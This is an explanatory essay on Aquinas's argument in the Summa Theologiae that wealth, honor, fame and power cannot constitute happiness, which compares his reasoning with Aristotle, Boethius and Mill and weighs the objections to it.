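# Aquinas's argument that wealth, honor, fame, power and pleasure cannot constitute happiness

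## What Aquinas is asking and how he tests an answer

Thomas Aquinas (about 1225–1274) was a Dominican friar who taught theology in Paris and Italy. He began his best-known work, the *Summa Theologiae* (“summary of theology”), in the mid-1260s as a textbook for theology students and left it unfinished when he died. At the start of its second part, written around 1270, he asks what could make a human being happy. He considers the most common answers, among them money, reputation, power and pleasure, and argues that each one fails. He concludes that only God can satisfy the human will completely.

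The *Summa Theologiae* has three parts. Part I covers God and creation, Part II human action, and Part III Christ and the sacraments. Part II is so long that it is divided into two halves, the first of which scholars cite as I-II. In the prologue to I-II, Aquinas says that, having discussed God, he will turn to the human being as God's image, a creature with free will and control over its own actions. He discusses happiness before virtue, law and grace because he thinks we have to know the goal of a life before we can say what helps or hinders it.

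This opening treatise has five "questions", which are really topics. Question 1 is about the final end, the thing for whose sake a person wants everything else. Question 2 is about what happiness lies in, question 3 about what it is, question 4 about what it requires, and question 5 about how people reach it. Aquinas divides question 2, *The Things That Man's Beatitude Lies In*, into eight articles. He asks in turn whether happiness lies in riches, honors, fame or glory, power, a good of the body, pleasure, a good of the soul, and finally any created good, meaning any good other than God.

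### How an article works

An article settles a single yes-or-no question and always has the same four parts. Aquinas begins with objections, which are arguments for the answer he will reject. A short passage beginning “on the contrary” then supports the opposite answer, usually by citing Scripture, a Church Father or a philosopher. Next he gives his own answer, and finally he replies to the objections one at a time.

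In *Of Man's Last End* (question 1, article 7), for example, Aquinas asks whether all people have the same final end. He lists three objections: sinners turn away from God, people lead very different lives, and actions belong to individuals, who differ from one another. Against these he cites Augustine, the bishop of Hippo (354–430), who wrote that all people agree in wanting happiness. Aquinas answers that both sides are right about something, and he distinguishes what each gets right. In his replies he uses this distinction to answer the objections. Sinners, for instance, still want a final end, but they look for it in the wrong place.

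Because of this form, each candidate in question 2 gets a defense before Aquinas attacks it. The defense is not always the best one available. Some objections rest on a verse of Scripture or a line from Aristotle that a medieval student would have had to reconcile with the official answer. The first argument for riches, for instance, is a line from Ecclesiastes: “All things obey money.”

### Two distinctions

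In article 7, Aquinas distinguishes the idea of a final end from the thing in which people think they find it. Everyone wants a final end, which he describes as the fulfilment of one's own perfection, but people disagree about what would bring that fulfilment. Some choose riches, others pleasure or something else. On this account, a miser and a pleasure-seeker have the same goal but disagree about where it is, and one or both can be wrong.

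Aquinas compares this to taste. Everybody enjoys what is sweet, though one person likes the sweetness of wine best and another the sweetness of honey. The best of sweet things, he says, is the one that the person with the best taste enjoys most, and in the same way the most complete good is the one that a person with well-ordered affections wants as a final end. The comparison makes room for error about happiness, but it does not tell anyone how to pick out the person with well-ordered affections. Somebody who did not already share Aquinas’s view of the good would pick a different judge. The arguments of question 2 therefore have to stand without it. (Whether each person must have a single final end in the first place is a further dispute.)

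In article 8 Aquinas distinguishes the thing that makes someone happy from that person's attainment of it. His example is again the miser, whose end can correctly be described as either money or the possession of money. Similarly, a falling stone's end is either the lower place or being in that place. For human beings, the final end as a thing is God, and the final end as an attainment is knowing and loving God. Strictly speaking, "happiness" refers to the attainment.

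Brachtendorf (2016), in *Augustine and Aristotle in Aquinas’ Doctrine of Happiness*, shows that much of the treatise depends on the distinction between the thing sought (*finis cuius*) and the having of it (*finis quo*). In question 2, Aquinas asks which thing would make a person happy if they had it, which is narrower than asking for a definition of happiness. He turns to the having in question 3. He also uses the distinction in article 7 of question 2, where he asks whether happiness is a good of the soul. He answers that people attain happiness through the soul, so the attainment belongs to the soul, but the thing they attain lies outside it.

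### The word *beatitudo*

"Happiness" only roughly translates Aquinas's word *beatitudo*. In current English it often means a mood, or contentment with how things are going. Even researchers who measure happiness measure different things. Stenberg (2016), in *Aquinas on Happiness*, notes that some ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, while others ask about pleasure and other feelings. In the figures he cites, the United States ranked 14th among nations by one method and 57th by the other. *Beatitudo* is the condition of a person who has the complete good of a human life, which is different from both satisfaction and pleasant feelings, and someone can feel thoroughly content without being in it.

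One English usage comes closer. Someone who says “I thought I was happy then, but now I know I wasn’t” may mean that the good feelings were real but something else was missing. Stenberg keeps the translation “happiness” partly for this reason, and partly because *beatitudo* does include enjoyment and is closely connected with living well. He thinks the obvious alternative, “blessedness”, wrongly suggests an exclusively religious ideal or a state that simply happens to people. Aquinas also uses the word *felicitas*, nearly always for happiness on earth, while *beatitudo* covers happiness both on earth and in heaven.

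### What a candidate has to pass

Aquinas never sets out his criteria in one place. Collected from questions 1 and 2, they come to five.

1. People want it for itself. If they want a thing only as a means, their end is whatever it is a means to.
2. It is complete. Once a person has it, there is nothing further to desire.
3. It lacks nothing necessary. Whoever has it is not still in need of some other human good, such as wisdom or bodily health.
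4. It is incompatible with evil. A bad person cannot have it, and nobody comes to harm because of it.
5. It is not owed to luck. Human beings are directed toward happiness by their nature, so it must come from principles within them, whereas outside causes, and very often fortune, hand out riches and power.

The demand that people want the final end for itself comes from Aristotle. In his commentary on the *Nicomachean Ethics*, under the heading *The Good for Man*, Aquinas explains why there must be such an end: if people wanted every single thing for the sake of another, the series would never stop and desire would be pointless. Completeness appears in question 1, article 5. The remaining three tests come from a set of four general arguments at the end of the article on power, where Aquinas turns them on riches, honor, fame and power together. (Two of the four concern evil, and the list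 above combines them.)

Completeness and lacking nothing necessary are different requirements, because the first is about desire and the second is about need. A person with very modest wishes might have them all granted and still be ignorant and ill, and Aquinas would not call that person happy. According to Stenberg, both requirements come from the idea of happiness as the “complete good” (*bonum perfectum*) for a human being. From that idea Aquinas infers that happiness satisfies every desire and that it perfects the person who has it. Boethius had already described happiness in *Consolation of Philosophy, Book 3, Prose 2* as a good that “once obtained leaves nothing more to be desired”, since one could still wish for anything it lacked.

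Aquinas's argument depends heavily on this starting point, which he defines more than he defends. Someone who thinks a happy life can lack some goods will see no reason to rule out money or friendship merely for leaving something out. The five tests also work better against some goods than others. Wealth and power can come by luck and belong to bad people, which counts heavily against them. These objections are much weaker against a good like virtue, which people don't get by luck and bad people don't have, so Aquinas needs the requirement of completeness to rule it out.

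The tests apply to what Aquinas calls perfect happiness, the vision of God's essence after death. People can reach it only with God's help and cannot lose it once they have it. Aquinas also recognizes an imperfect happiness, which people can acquire in this life by their natural powers, through virtuous activity and the pursuit of truth. They can lose it through illness or a fall into vice. Unlike perfect happiness, it requires a reasonably healthy body, friends and some external goods (goods outside a person's body and soul, such as food or money). In question 4, Aquinas thus includes several of the candidates he rejected in question 2 among the conditions of a good life on earth. Interpreters disagree about how substantial this earthly happiness is. Stenberg considers it real but lesser, and open to a plumber or a nurse who does genuinely good work and enjoys it. Brachtendorf stresses the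 passages where Aquinas follows Augustine on the ills of this life, and reads earthly happiness as mostly hope for the life to come. On either reading, when Aquinas says that happiness cannot lie in wealth, he means that wealth is not the complete good. It can still be useful or even necessary in this life.

### Where the candidates come from

The list predates Aquinas. In Book I, chapter 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle reviews the lives that people commonly think best. He dismisses the life of pleasure as fit for cattle. He finds honor too superficial, because it depends on those who give it. He considers virtue insufficient by itself, since a virtuous person might sleep through life or suffer terribly. He postpones discussing the life of contemplation and remarks that wealth is plainly not the good he is seeking, because it is only useful for something else.

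The other main source is Boethius, a Roman statesman of the early sixth century, who wrote the *Consolation of Philosophy* in prison while awaiting execution. It is a dialogue between the prisoner and Philosophy, who appears to him as a woman. In Book II she argues that the gifts of fortune, such as riches, office and fame, were never truly his. In Book III she examines five things that people take for happiness and what they hope to get from each. The chapter summary in Standard Ebooks' *True Happiness and False* lists these as wealth for contentment, rank for reverence, sovereignty for power, glory for renown, and pleasure for gladness of heart. By the ninth prose section of Book III, the prisoner agrees that none of the five provides what people hope to get from it. Philosophy explains that the true good is simple and undivided, and that people go wrong by breaking it into pieces and pursuing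 the pieces separately.

*St. Thomas's Prologue to Question 2* (2020), part of a commentary on the treatise, discusses some critics' complaint that Aquinas only retraced Aristotle's steps. The complaint is hard to sustain for question 2. Aquinas takes the "on the contrary" passage from Boethius in the articles on riches, fame, power and pleasure, from Aristotle only in the article on honor, and from Augustine in the last article. But he prefers a different kind of objection from Boethius, who mostly asks whether a good provides what people expect from it, and finds for example that riches increase a person's wants. Aquinas uses that sort of evidence too, but his main arguments don't depend on it. Money, for example, would still be a means even if it bought everything it was supposed to buy.

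Aquinas had already gone through the list in *The Summa Against the Gentiles* (*Summa contra Gentiles*), which he wrote between 1259 and 1264. He eliminates the candidates in chapters 27 to 37 of *Summa Contra Gentiles, Book III. Of Providence*. The table shows the order of the candidates in each work.

| | Aristotle, *Ethics* I.5 | Boethius, *Consolation* III | *Summa contra Gentiles* III | *Summa Theologiae* I-II, q. 2 |
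|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pleasure | wealth | bodily pleasure | wealth |
| 2 | honor | rank | honor | honor |
| 3 | virtue | sovereignty | glory | fame or glory |
| 4 | contemplation (put off) | glory | wealth | power |
| 5 | wealth | pleasure | power | a good of the body |
| 6 | | | goods of the body | pleasure |
| 7 | | | the senses | a good of the soul |
| 8 | | | moral virtue, prudence, art | any created good |

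The earlier version starts with pleasure and then honor, as Aristotle does. In the later one, Aquinas starts with wealth, as Boethius does, and moves pleasure well down the list. The new order goes from goods outside the person to those of the body, then those of the soul, then whatever lies beyond the soul. It matches a ranking that Aquinas states in the article on bodily goods, where external goods serve the body and the body serves the soul.

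The arguments changed as well. In the *Summa contra Gentiles* Aquinas gives many short proofs, including nine against bodily pleasure alone, but gives no arguments in favor of most candidates. He also repeats himself from chapter to chapter. He says that bad people can have honor, riches, power and health, each in a different place, and he cites luck against both riches and power. In the *Summa Theologiae* he gathers these recurring points into the four general arguments, so each article can focus on what is specific to its candidate. Some of that material is new, such as the division of wealth into natural and artificial, and the contrast between human knowledge of a person and God's. He drops other arguments, including the claim that fame cannot be the highest good because it is nobler to know than to be known.

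The largest change is in the ending. The earlier series rejects moral virtue, prudence (good judgment about what to do) and art (skill in making things) in separate chapters, then closes in chapter 37 with an activity, the contemplation of God. Its candidates include both things a person might possess, such as riches, and things a person does, such as an act of prudence. Aquinas already distinguished God from the knowing of God when he wrote those chapters, but Brachtendorf notes that he had no fixed terms for the distinction in that work. In the *Summa Theologiae* he has the terms and builds on them. He covers virtue, prudence and skill in a single article on the goods of the soul, ends question 2 with God as the thing sought, and leaves the activity by which a person reaches God for question 3.

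## The case for wealth, and Aquinas's answer

Few philosophers have argued that happiness lies in being rich, but many people live as if it did, and Aquinas starts with their view. Article 1 of *The Things That Man's Beatitude Lies In* gives three arguments for wealth, each a sentence or two long. He gives better versions of two of them elsewhere, when he explains why greed is so powerful.

### Three arguments for money

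The first argument is that happiness, as the final end, should be whatever has the strongest hold on human affections, and money seems to have that hold. In the article, Aquinas supports the claim about money only with the verse about all things obeying money. In *One Sin as a Cause of Another Sin*, a later question of the *Summa*, he explains that money attracts people more than any single good does because it is useful for every worldly purpose. Someone who needs a roof has no use for a barrel of wine but might be able to use the money from selling it.

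The second argument starts from Boethius's description of happiness as a state made complete by gathering all goods together. Aristotle had called money a kind of guarantee, since whoever holds it can later exchange it for whatever they want. A person with enough money therefore seems to have every good already. Aquinas takes this idea seriously in his discussion of greed, New Advent's *The vices opposed to liberality, and in the first place, of covetousness*, where he says that happiness must be self-sufficient and that riches “give great promise of self-sufficiency”. He adds that money resembles happiness because it can buy everything that appeals to the senses and so contains all those things “virtually”. This is the strongest point he makes for wealth in these texts, and it explains how a sensible person could mistake wealth for happiness.

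The third argument is about desire. People never stop wanting the highest good, so the desire for it seems to have no limit. The desire for money has no limit either, since according to Ecclesiastes a greedy person never has enough of it.

### Mill's stronger case

All three arguments are open to the reply that a useful thing is only a means. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill answers this reply in *Utilitarianism* (1863). He agrees that money starts as a means and is in itself no more desirable than “any heap of glittering pebbles”. But people come to associate it with the things it buys, until they want it for itself. His evidence is that the desire to have money is often stronger than the desire to spend it, and can keep growing while the desires it used to serve fade. For example, an old man who no longer cares about travel or good food may still care very much about his bank balance.

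At that point, Mill argues, money has become part of the man's happiness, just as music is part of a music lover's. He says the same of power and fame. Unlike money, these give some pleasure directly, but he thinks most of their attraction comes from helping people get the other things they want.

Mill sees nothing wrong with this. Human beings start out with only a few simple pleasures, and life would be poor if they could not learn to enjoy other things. Acquired pleasures last longer, fill more of a life, and can even be more intense. He thinks people learn to love virtue for itself in the same way. His one limit is that the love of money, power or fame must not do more harm than good to the general happiness.

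His view of evidence also makes the case hard to answer. He argues that just as the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. If so, a person who wants money for its own sake has given all the evidence there could be that money is good for them in itself.

### Means and ends

Aquinas bases his answer on a distinction between two kinds of wealth in Book I of Aristotle's *Politics*. Natural wealth meets bodily needs directly, and Aquinas's examples are food, drink, clothing, vehicles and housing. Artificial wealth, such as money, meets no bodily need. People invented it to measure prices and make exchange easier.

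1. People want the final end for itself, and not for the sake of anything further.
2. They want natural wealth in order to sustain human life.
3. Natural wealth therefore exists for the sake of human beings and cannot be their final end.
4. They want artificial wealth only in order to buy natural wealth.
5. Artificial wealth is therefore a means to a means, and has even less claim to be the final end.
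6. Since all wealth is of one kind or the other, happiness cannot lie in wealth.

Aristotle illustrated the gap between money and real wealth with Midas, who turned everything he touched to gold and so had nothing to eat. Thakkar (2023), in *Aristotle on Moneymaking*, describes money on Aristotle's account as “doubly distanced” from the source of its value. Money is worth something only if it buys useful things, and useful things are worth something only if they help a person to live and act well. Aristotle's idea of wealth therefore depends on his view of the good life. As Thakkar reads him, possessions that contribute nothing to such a life are not really wealth. Aquinas assumes less in article 1, because a reader can agree that food is for the people who eat it without agreeing with Aristotle about how they should live.

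Step 4 is false as it stands. People also spend money on paintings, parties and titles, none of which keeps them alive. Aquinas knows this, since in his discussion of greed he lists pleasures and honors among the things money can obtain. The argument still works if step 4 says only that people want money for what it can get them. Money is still a means even when it buys something worth having for itself, such as an evening of music.

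The same repair helps with the argument that having money amounts to having every good. Aquinas replies that money buys only what is for sale, and wisdom is not. A rich fool can hire an excellent teacher but can't pay the teacher to understand for him. Aquinas leaves out another difficulty, which is that someone who can afford a good does not yet have it, and money spent on one good can't be spent on another, so no one can use it to get every good at once.

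In the chapter *That Man's Happiness does not consist in Riches* of his earlier *Summa contra Gentiles*, Aquinas gives five short arguments against wealth. Two are the arguments from means and from luck. A third is that a person's highest good must be better than the person, whereas riches are lower than the people who use them. The other two concern spending. Riches do people most good when they part with them, and we praise someone more for giving money away than for getting it, so the highest good can hardly be the possession of money. A footnote in CCEL's online copy of the chapter raises the objection that happiness may lie in spending riches, which a person must first have. Aquinas could accept most of this. Spending well is an act of generosity, so the good would lie in the generous act, and the money would be a means to it.

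### Two endless desires

Preachers and moralists usually attack wealth by saying that the rich always want more. Aquinas agrees that they do, but he says so only in his reply to the third objection. His main answer doesn't depend on this claim, so studies of income and satisfaction can't show whether that answer is right, though they may be relevant to the reply.

Aquinas first limits the objection to artificial wealth, the only kind people desire endlessly. The desire for natural wealth has a limit, because at some point a person has enough food and shelter. In *Concupiscence*, a question on desire for pleasant things, he offers two explanations. The first is that bodily desires aim at a definite amount. Nobody wants an infinite amount of food at once, though people get hungry again after eating. Other desires depend on what people think is good, and they can always imagine more of it, just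 as they can always think of a larger number. Someone can therefore want to be as rich as possible without a particular sum in mind.

The second explanation comes from Aristotle. People want an end without limit, but they want a means only as far as the end requires. A patient wants as much health as possible, but only enough medicine to bring it about. Edward Skidelsky makes the same point with aspirin in *Thomistic Economics*, his First Things review of *Aquinas and the Market* by the economist and theologian Mary Hirschfeld. We want enough aspirin to cure the headache, and more is useless or dangerous. Likewise, people who want money for the necessities of life want a limited amount, while people who have made it their end want it without limit. Endless desire is therefore a sign that someone is treating money as an end, but it cannot support the objection, which requires evidence that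 they are right to do so.

Aquinas then contrasts this desire with the desire for the highest good, which continues because that good is inexhaustible. The more fully people possess the highest good, the better they know it, the more they love it, and the less they care about anything else. The opposite happens with riches and other temporal goods. Once people have them, they see how little these goods can do, look down on them, and want something different, so their desire continues because they are disappointed.

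This describes somebody who buys a bigger house and is bored with it within a year well enough, but it fits the miser badly. A blog post, *Aquinas on the two forms of the infinitude of desire* (2014), points out that a rich miser wants more riches, not something else, and never despises the ones he has. The post suggests two ways of reading Aquinas. He may mean that people move back and forth among temporal goods, from money to sex to fame and back, without ever finally giving up on any of them. Or the important contrast may be that people who have God learn that he is sufficient, while people who have money learn that it is not.

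The second reading is closer to the text, because Aquinas explains both desires by what people come to know. But the claim about the miser still fails on this reading, because a miser may own a fortune for fifty years and never learn that wealth is insufficient. Nobody can check the contrasting claim about the highest good in this life either, since Aquinas thinks that people possess that good fully only after death. The reply still answers the objection by showing that a desire can be endless for more than one reason, though on its own it would be a weak argument against wealth.

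### Is the miser making a mistake?

Mill's miser wants money for itself, and Aquinas agrees that there are such people. In question 1 of the *Summa Theologiae* he says that some people desire riches as their complete good. This seems to conflict with step 4, which says that people want money only for what it buys, but the two passages are consistent if the argument in article 1 is about what wealth is fit to be. On that reading, money is for buying things however a miser feels about it, and he is wrong to treat it as his final end. Mill, however, thinks the only evidence of what is worth wanting is what people do want, so Aquinas needs some reason to say that the miser is mistaken.

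His reply to the first objection looks like an attempt to give one. He says that the foolish majority, who know only the bodily goods that money can buy, think all things obey money. He adds that we should take our view of human goods from the wise, and repeats the comparison with taste from question 1.

The comparison does not show how to identify the wise, and if they are simply the people who rank wisdom above money, the argument is circular. Aquinas hints at a better test when he describes the foolish as people who know only one kind of good. By that test, the wise know both kinds and can compare them. Mill could hardly object, because he uses a similar test in chapter 2 of *Utilitarianism*, where he ranks pleasures by the preferences of people who have experienced both. But the test might not give the result Aquinas wants, because some people have education, friends and leisure and still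 care most about money. If Aquinas says that their taste must be out of order, his argument is circular again.

Aquinas needs much less than this to answer the first objection, which infers that money is people's highest good from how strongly they are attached to it. He need only reply that people can be strongly attached to the wrong thing. That reply would not persuade Mill, so an answer to him has to start from something he accepts.

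Money was originally valuable only for what it could buy. If a government cancelled its old banknotes, a miser with a trunk full of them would probably stop wanting them as soon as he heard, even though he had never meant to spend any. A music lover doesn't stop loving a song on hearing that it is useless. This suggests that the miser cared about purchasing power all along. Mill could reply that the miser wants purchasing power for itself. That position is consistent but odd, since it makes the mere ability to buy things good for someone who will never buy them.

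Mill's theory of value causes him more trouble. He holds that nothing is good except pleasure and the means to it, and that to want a thing for itself is to find the idea of it pleasant. Money can then be part of the miser's happiness only because having it pleases him. Aquinas describes the miser in almost the same way in the New Advent text on greed, saying that the covetous man enjoys thinking of himself as the owner of riches. If the pleasure is what makes the miser's life good, the money is only its source, and Mill's argument supports pleasure rather than wealth. Aquinas considers pleasure separately in article 6. Mill also writes that such a person is made happy by possessing money, “or thinks he would be”. He passes over the difference, but it matters a great deal to Aquinas, because people can be wrong about what would make them happy.

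Much of the remaining disagreement is smaller than it looks. Mill says that money can be a part of happiness, and Aquinas denies that it is the whole. Both could be right, unless happiness is not a sum of separate goods at all. They really do part ways over a miser who is rich, pleased with his money and no trouble to anybody. Mill has no complaint against him. Aquinas thinks that he wrongs himself, because he has let his affections become disordered, even if he never takes a penny from anyone else. (Aquinas also doubts that such people are harmless, on the ground that one person cannot have too much without another having too little. That is much less plausible in an economy that grows.)

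Article 1 shows that money is by its nature a means, and Mill admits that it started as one. That doesn't prove Aquinas right about this miser, however. To conclude that nobody should love money for itself, Aquinas also needs a premise that he and Aristotle assume and Mill does not, that a thing's natural purpose limits how we ought to value it.

### What wealth is good for

In question 4, article 7, Aquinas says that the imperfect happiness of this life requires some external goods, but only as instruments, not as part of happiness itself. He and Mill disagree on this point. For Aquinas, earthly happiness is virtuous activity, and people cannot think or act well for long without food and shelter. A life of practical virtue requires more external goods than a life of contemplation, since a generous person must have something to give. Aquinas considers the contemplative life closer to perfect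 happiness partly because it requires fewer of these goods.

Perfect happiness requires none of these goods, because they serve the needs of a mortal body, and the blessed either have no body or have one that no longer needs them. When Scripture promises the saints food, wealth and a kingdom, Aquinas reads the promises as metaphors. The wealth, for example, signifies that God is enough for them.

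If wealth is an instrument, there is a right amount of it, as there is of medicine. Aquinas sets the amount at what a person needs to live in keeping with their "condition of life", and he calls it greed to want more. A medieval reader would have known roughly what a knight or a baker needed. Skidelsky objects that this standard belongs to a society of fixed ranks, each with its own customary entitlements, and he doubts that people today could agree on a replacement. They can still accept Aquinas's point that more money is not always better, but they will have to work out for themselves how much is enough.

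## The case for honor, fame and power, and Aquinas's answer

Money is a weak candidate for happiness because people want it mainly for what it buys. Honor, fame and power are harder to dismiss on this ground. In the chapter of the *Ethics* on popular views of happiness, Aristotle treats honor as a better candidate than money because, as Aquinas explains in his commentary, people want honor for itself.

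Aquinas discusses honor, fame and power in articles 2, 3 and 4 of *The Things That Man's Beatitude Lies In*, and finishes with four general arguments against external goods.

### The case for honor

Honor is the respect people show someone for an excellence they see in him or her. The first argument in its favor combines two remarks by Aristotle, who calls happiness the reward of virtue in one book of the *Ethics* and says much the same of honor in another. If both are the reward of virtue, they would seem to be the same thing. The argument has some appeal in public life, where a city may put up a statue of a general who saved it because it cannot easily repay him. In his commentary, Aquinas says that those who place happiness in honor are the more refined people who are active in public affairs, where honor is the usual reward for success.

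The second argument is that happiness, as a perfect good, should belong above all to God and to the most excellent beings, and honor belongs to them in this way. The third is that people will lose anything else before they lose their honor. Officers have resigned their commissions over an insult, and families have sold their land to pay a debt no court would have enforced.

Aquinas accepts much of this. Elsewhere in the *Summa* he calls honor the best external good, partly because it is so close to virtue and partly because people put everything else aside to gain it or avoid disgrace.

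### Honor as a sign

Aquinas answers that people honor someone for an excellence they believe the person already has, so honor is a sign of that excellence and a testimony to it. A person is excellent above all because of happiness, and also because of the goods that give some share in it. Honor can therefore follow from happiness, but happiness cannot lie “principally” in honor.

In the *Summa contra Gentiles*, Aquinas argues that it is better to be worthy of honor than to receive it, because bad people can receive honor but only good people can deserve it. Suppose a town awards a medal for a rescue and a clerk posts it to the wrong man. The medal doesn't make him any braver, and the woman who carried out the rescue is just as brave without it.

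The same idea answers the three arguments. Virtuous people accept honor in place of a reward, because other people have nothing greater to give them, but the real reward of virtue is happiness. Anyone who did brave things for the sake of honor would have ambition instead of virtue. Honor does not make God excellent, though he deserves it. People want honor so badly because they want to be happy and want some assurance that they are, so they care most about honor from the wise, whose judgment they trust. In the *Ethics* commentary, Aquinas adds that they also seek it from those who know them best.

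Aquinas's explanation, that people want honor as evidence of their own excellence, fits a young physicist who would rather have one approving sentence from a great physicist than a prize from the local newspaper. It does not fit a man who fights a duel because he knows he is a coward and does not want anyone else to find out. He is not looking for evidence of his courage, since he knows he has none. Aquinas can still say that the man is wrong to care so much about the sign of courage when he lacks courage itself.

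Aquinas also argues that honor cannot be happiness because happiness is in the person who is happy, whereas honor is in the person who gives it. He gives a fuller version in the *Summa contra Gentiles*, where he says that happiness is a person's own most perfect activity, while honor is something that somebody else does. He adds that people reach happiness through virtue, and so through acts of their own will, but they cannot make others honor them.

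In a footnote to CCEL's *That Happiness does not consist in Honours nor in Human Glory*, the editor objects that happiness might lie in receiving honor, which involves an act of one's own mind. The editor adds that this would be close to the Stoic view that happiness is self-satisfaction. Aquinas's own distinction between a thing and having it supports the objection, since God too exists outside the person. A defender of honor could likewise say that other people give the honor but having it belongs to the recipient.

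The argument from signs is better because it does not depend on whether honor is in the person who gives it or the person who receives it. It also partly answers the footnote. If receiving honor is good because it assures people of their worth, then their worth matters more than the assurance.

### The case for fame

Aquinas defines glory, which he treats together with fame, as “clear knowledge accompanied by praise”. He credits the phrase to Ambrose here and to Augustine in a later question. Honor can come from one person in private, whereas fame in the usual sense requires many people to know of someone and approve.

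One argument for fame is that good things tend to spread their goodness, and nothing spreads a person's good as widely as fame. A doctor can treat only the patients who reach her, but her reputation may inspire students in countries she never visits. Another argument is that happiness is the most lasting good and fame can outlast death, as Homer's has for well over two thousand years. The third comes from St. Paul, who wrote that present sufferings are nothing beside the “glory to come”. If the saints receive glory for their sufferings, glory would seem to be happiness.

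### Which comes first, the good or its being known?

Aquinas agrees with Paul but says that Paul meant glory with God, not fame among human beings. His main argument is that people know things because those things exist, whereas things exist because God knows them. If Anna's neighbors know that she is happy, she must already be happy, so their knowledge cannot cause her happiness. Her happiness does depend on God's knowledge, and in that sense on her glory with God.

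His reply to the argument about spreading goodness makes a similar point without the theology. Fame does not make anyone happy, because if people are right about the good in a famous person, it was there before anyone heard of it, and if they are wrong, the person does not have it at all.

One could object that beliefs sometimes help to make themselves true. Depositors who think a bank is sound leave their money in it, which helps to keep it sound. A girl whose teachers think she is gifted may get harder work and become good at it. Aquinas accepts that human thought can be a cause, since he says in the *Summa contra Gentiles* that the form of a product exists in the craftsman's mind before it exists in the product. His claim about human knowledge is therefore true of people who observe something but not of people who make it. Still, fame in these examples is valuable only as a means. The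 girl is better off because of the ability that her reputation helped her gain.

A more serious difficulty is that a defender of fame can say that being known for something other than happiness makes people happy. A novelist might say that she is happy because thousands of readers know and love her books. Their knowledge presupposes that the books are good, but not that she was already happy. The argument about cause does not apply to her, because the good her readers know about is different from the good she gains from their knowing. The dilemma about true and false belief shows that deserved fame depends on an earlier good, but fame might still add something to that good.

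In a later part of the *Summa*, New Advent's *Question 132. Vainglory*, Aquinas argues that people need to know themselves to be complete but do not need others to know them, so fame is not something to want for itself. People may want it because it can lead others to praise God or imitate a good example, and can encourage the person praised to persevere and improve. The case of the doctor's reputation thus fits his view quite well. He calls the desire for fame vain when people want it for something that does not deserve it, from judges they cannot rely on, or for no good purpose.

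In article 3, Aquinas also argues that people's opinions are often wrong, especially about particular actions, and he quotes Boethius's remark that people who receive false praise must blush to hear it. A false rumor can also quickly destroy a reputation. When fame lasts, as Homer's has, Aquinas considers this incidental, because nothing about fame guarantees it. Homer has not been alive to enjoy his lasting fame, and anyone who thinks that fame after death is good for the dead would have to explain how.

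Article 3 leaves out an argument from the *Summa contra Gentiles*, where Aquinas says that people want fame in order to receive honor, so if honor is not the highest good, fame certainly is not. But in the question on vainglory in New Advent, he says that people love honor and praise because they expect to become better known through them. A politician may seek publicity to win office, and an actor may collect awards to stay in the public eye. Since people do not always seek one good for the sake of the other, he was right to drop the argument.

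Aquinas also leaves out a better argument from the earlier work. There he observes that people want others to know their good points and try to hide their bad ones. If being known were good regardless of what others knew, people would have no reason to hide anything. The fame they want therefore depends on their having good points, and he concludes that these are better than the fame.

### The case for power

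The first argument for power is that everything seeks to resemble God, and rulers seem to resemble God more than other people do, which is why Scripture sometimes calls them gods. The second is that being able to govern others as well as oneself seems a greater perfection than governing oneself alone. A mayor who runs a city well does more good than an equally capable person who manages only a household. The third is that people avoid servitude more than anything else, so its opposite, power, may be what they want most.

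Aquinas gives two specific arguments against this. The first, from Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, is that power is a “principle”, meaning a starting point from which action or change comes, while happiness is the final end. The ability to speak French is for speaking French. Similarly, a minister who has just taken office can now do many things, but has yet to decide which of them are worth doing. (The argument assumes that there is a final end beyond power, which the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes denied.)

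The second is that people can use power well or badly, whereas happiness is a complete good. Aquinas says that if any kind of happiness were connected with power, it would lie in using power well, which requires virtue. In the *Summa contra Gentiles*, he points out that we do not call people good because they can do good, or bad because they can do harm.

Aquinas answers the theological argument in the same way. God's power is the same as God's goodness, so God cannot misuse it. Because a human ruler can misuse power, he has to resemble God in goodness as well as in power. The example of the mayor likewise shows only that ruling a city well is very good, since ruling it badly also requires power and is very bad.

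Aquinas says that people avoid servitude because it prevents them from using their own powers well. This can't be the whole explanation, because a servant with an easygoing master might be free in practice to do almost anything worthwhile and still hate having a master. A simpler fault in the argument from servitude is that the opposite of servitude is freedom, and people can be free without ruling anybody.

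Boethius adds that power does not relieve worry, and that a ruler who frightens the people around him may be more afraid of them than they are of him. Aquinas suggests in the *Summa contra Gentiles* that this is because human power depends on what other people want and think, which changes easily. Greater power depends on more people, so it can fail in more ways. For example, a village headman needs the goodwill of a few families, while an emperor needs an army, a treasury and dozens of governors.

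This is shrewd, but it leaves out the tyrant who is secure and untroubled. The argument that power is only a starting point applies to him too. If he answers that he wants power because he loves giving orders, then he values an activity, or the pleasure he takes in it, and power is still what makes it possible.

### Four arguments against all external goods

Aquinas states the general arguments briefly:

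1. Happiness is incompatible with evil, but bad people have wealth, honor, fame and power too.
2. A happy person lacks no necessary good, but someone who has gained any one of these four may still lack wisdom or health.
3. Happiness harms nobody, but riches sometimes harm their owner, and Aquinas says that the same is obvious of the other three.
4. People are directed toward happiness from within, but these four goods come from outside causes, and very often from luck.

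Stenberg finds these arguments especially revealing because they show how much Aquinas expects of happiness. Stenberg thinks no external good could plausibly meet that standard, but most people who value honor or power do not claim that they meet it. The arguments may also rule out things that nearly everyone counts as part of a good life, such as health and friendship.

**Bad people have them.** Aquinas argues that happiness contains no evil, so nobody evil can have it, yet evil people can have honor, fame and power. The second claim does not follow from the first by itself, since a flawless diamond can belong to a thief. Aquinas supplies the missing step in the chapter on honor in the *Summa contra Gentiles*: a perfect good excludes evil completely, so whoever possesses it cannot be evil. This works only if having the good makes the whole person good. The argument therefore assumes that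 a happy person must be morally good, which anyone who thinks a tyrant can be happy would reject.

In question 4, article 4, Aquinas defends this premise in two ways. People must have a rightly directed will before they can reach happiness, just as an arrow must fly straight to hit its target. They must still have one once they are happy, because happiness is seeing God, who is goodness itself, and anyone who sees God loves everything else in relation to God. The second defense assumes that happiness lies in God, which Aquinas has not yet shown by question 2, article 4. The comparison with the arrow does not settle much either, because it leaves open what happiness is, and if happiness were power, a ruthless will might be well directed toward it.

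The argument also excludes health, as Aquinas accepts in the *Summa contra Gentiles*. It is less clear whether it excludes friendship. Thieves can be loyal to each other, but Aristotle thought the best kind of friendship exists only between good people. If he was right, the argument does not exclude that kind.

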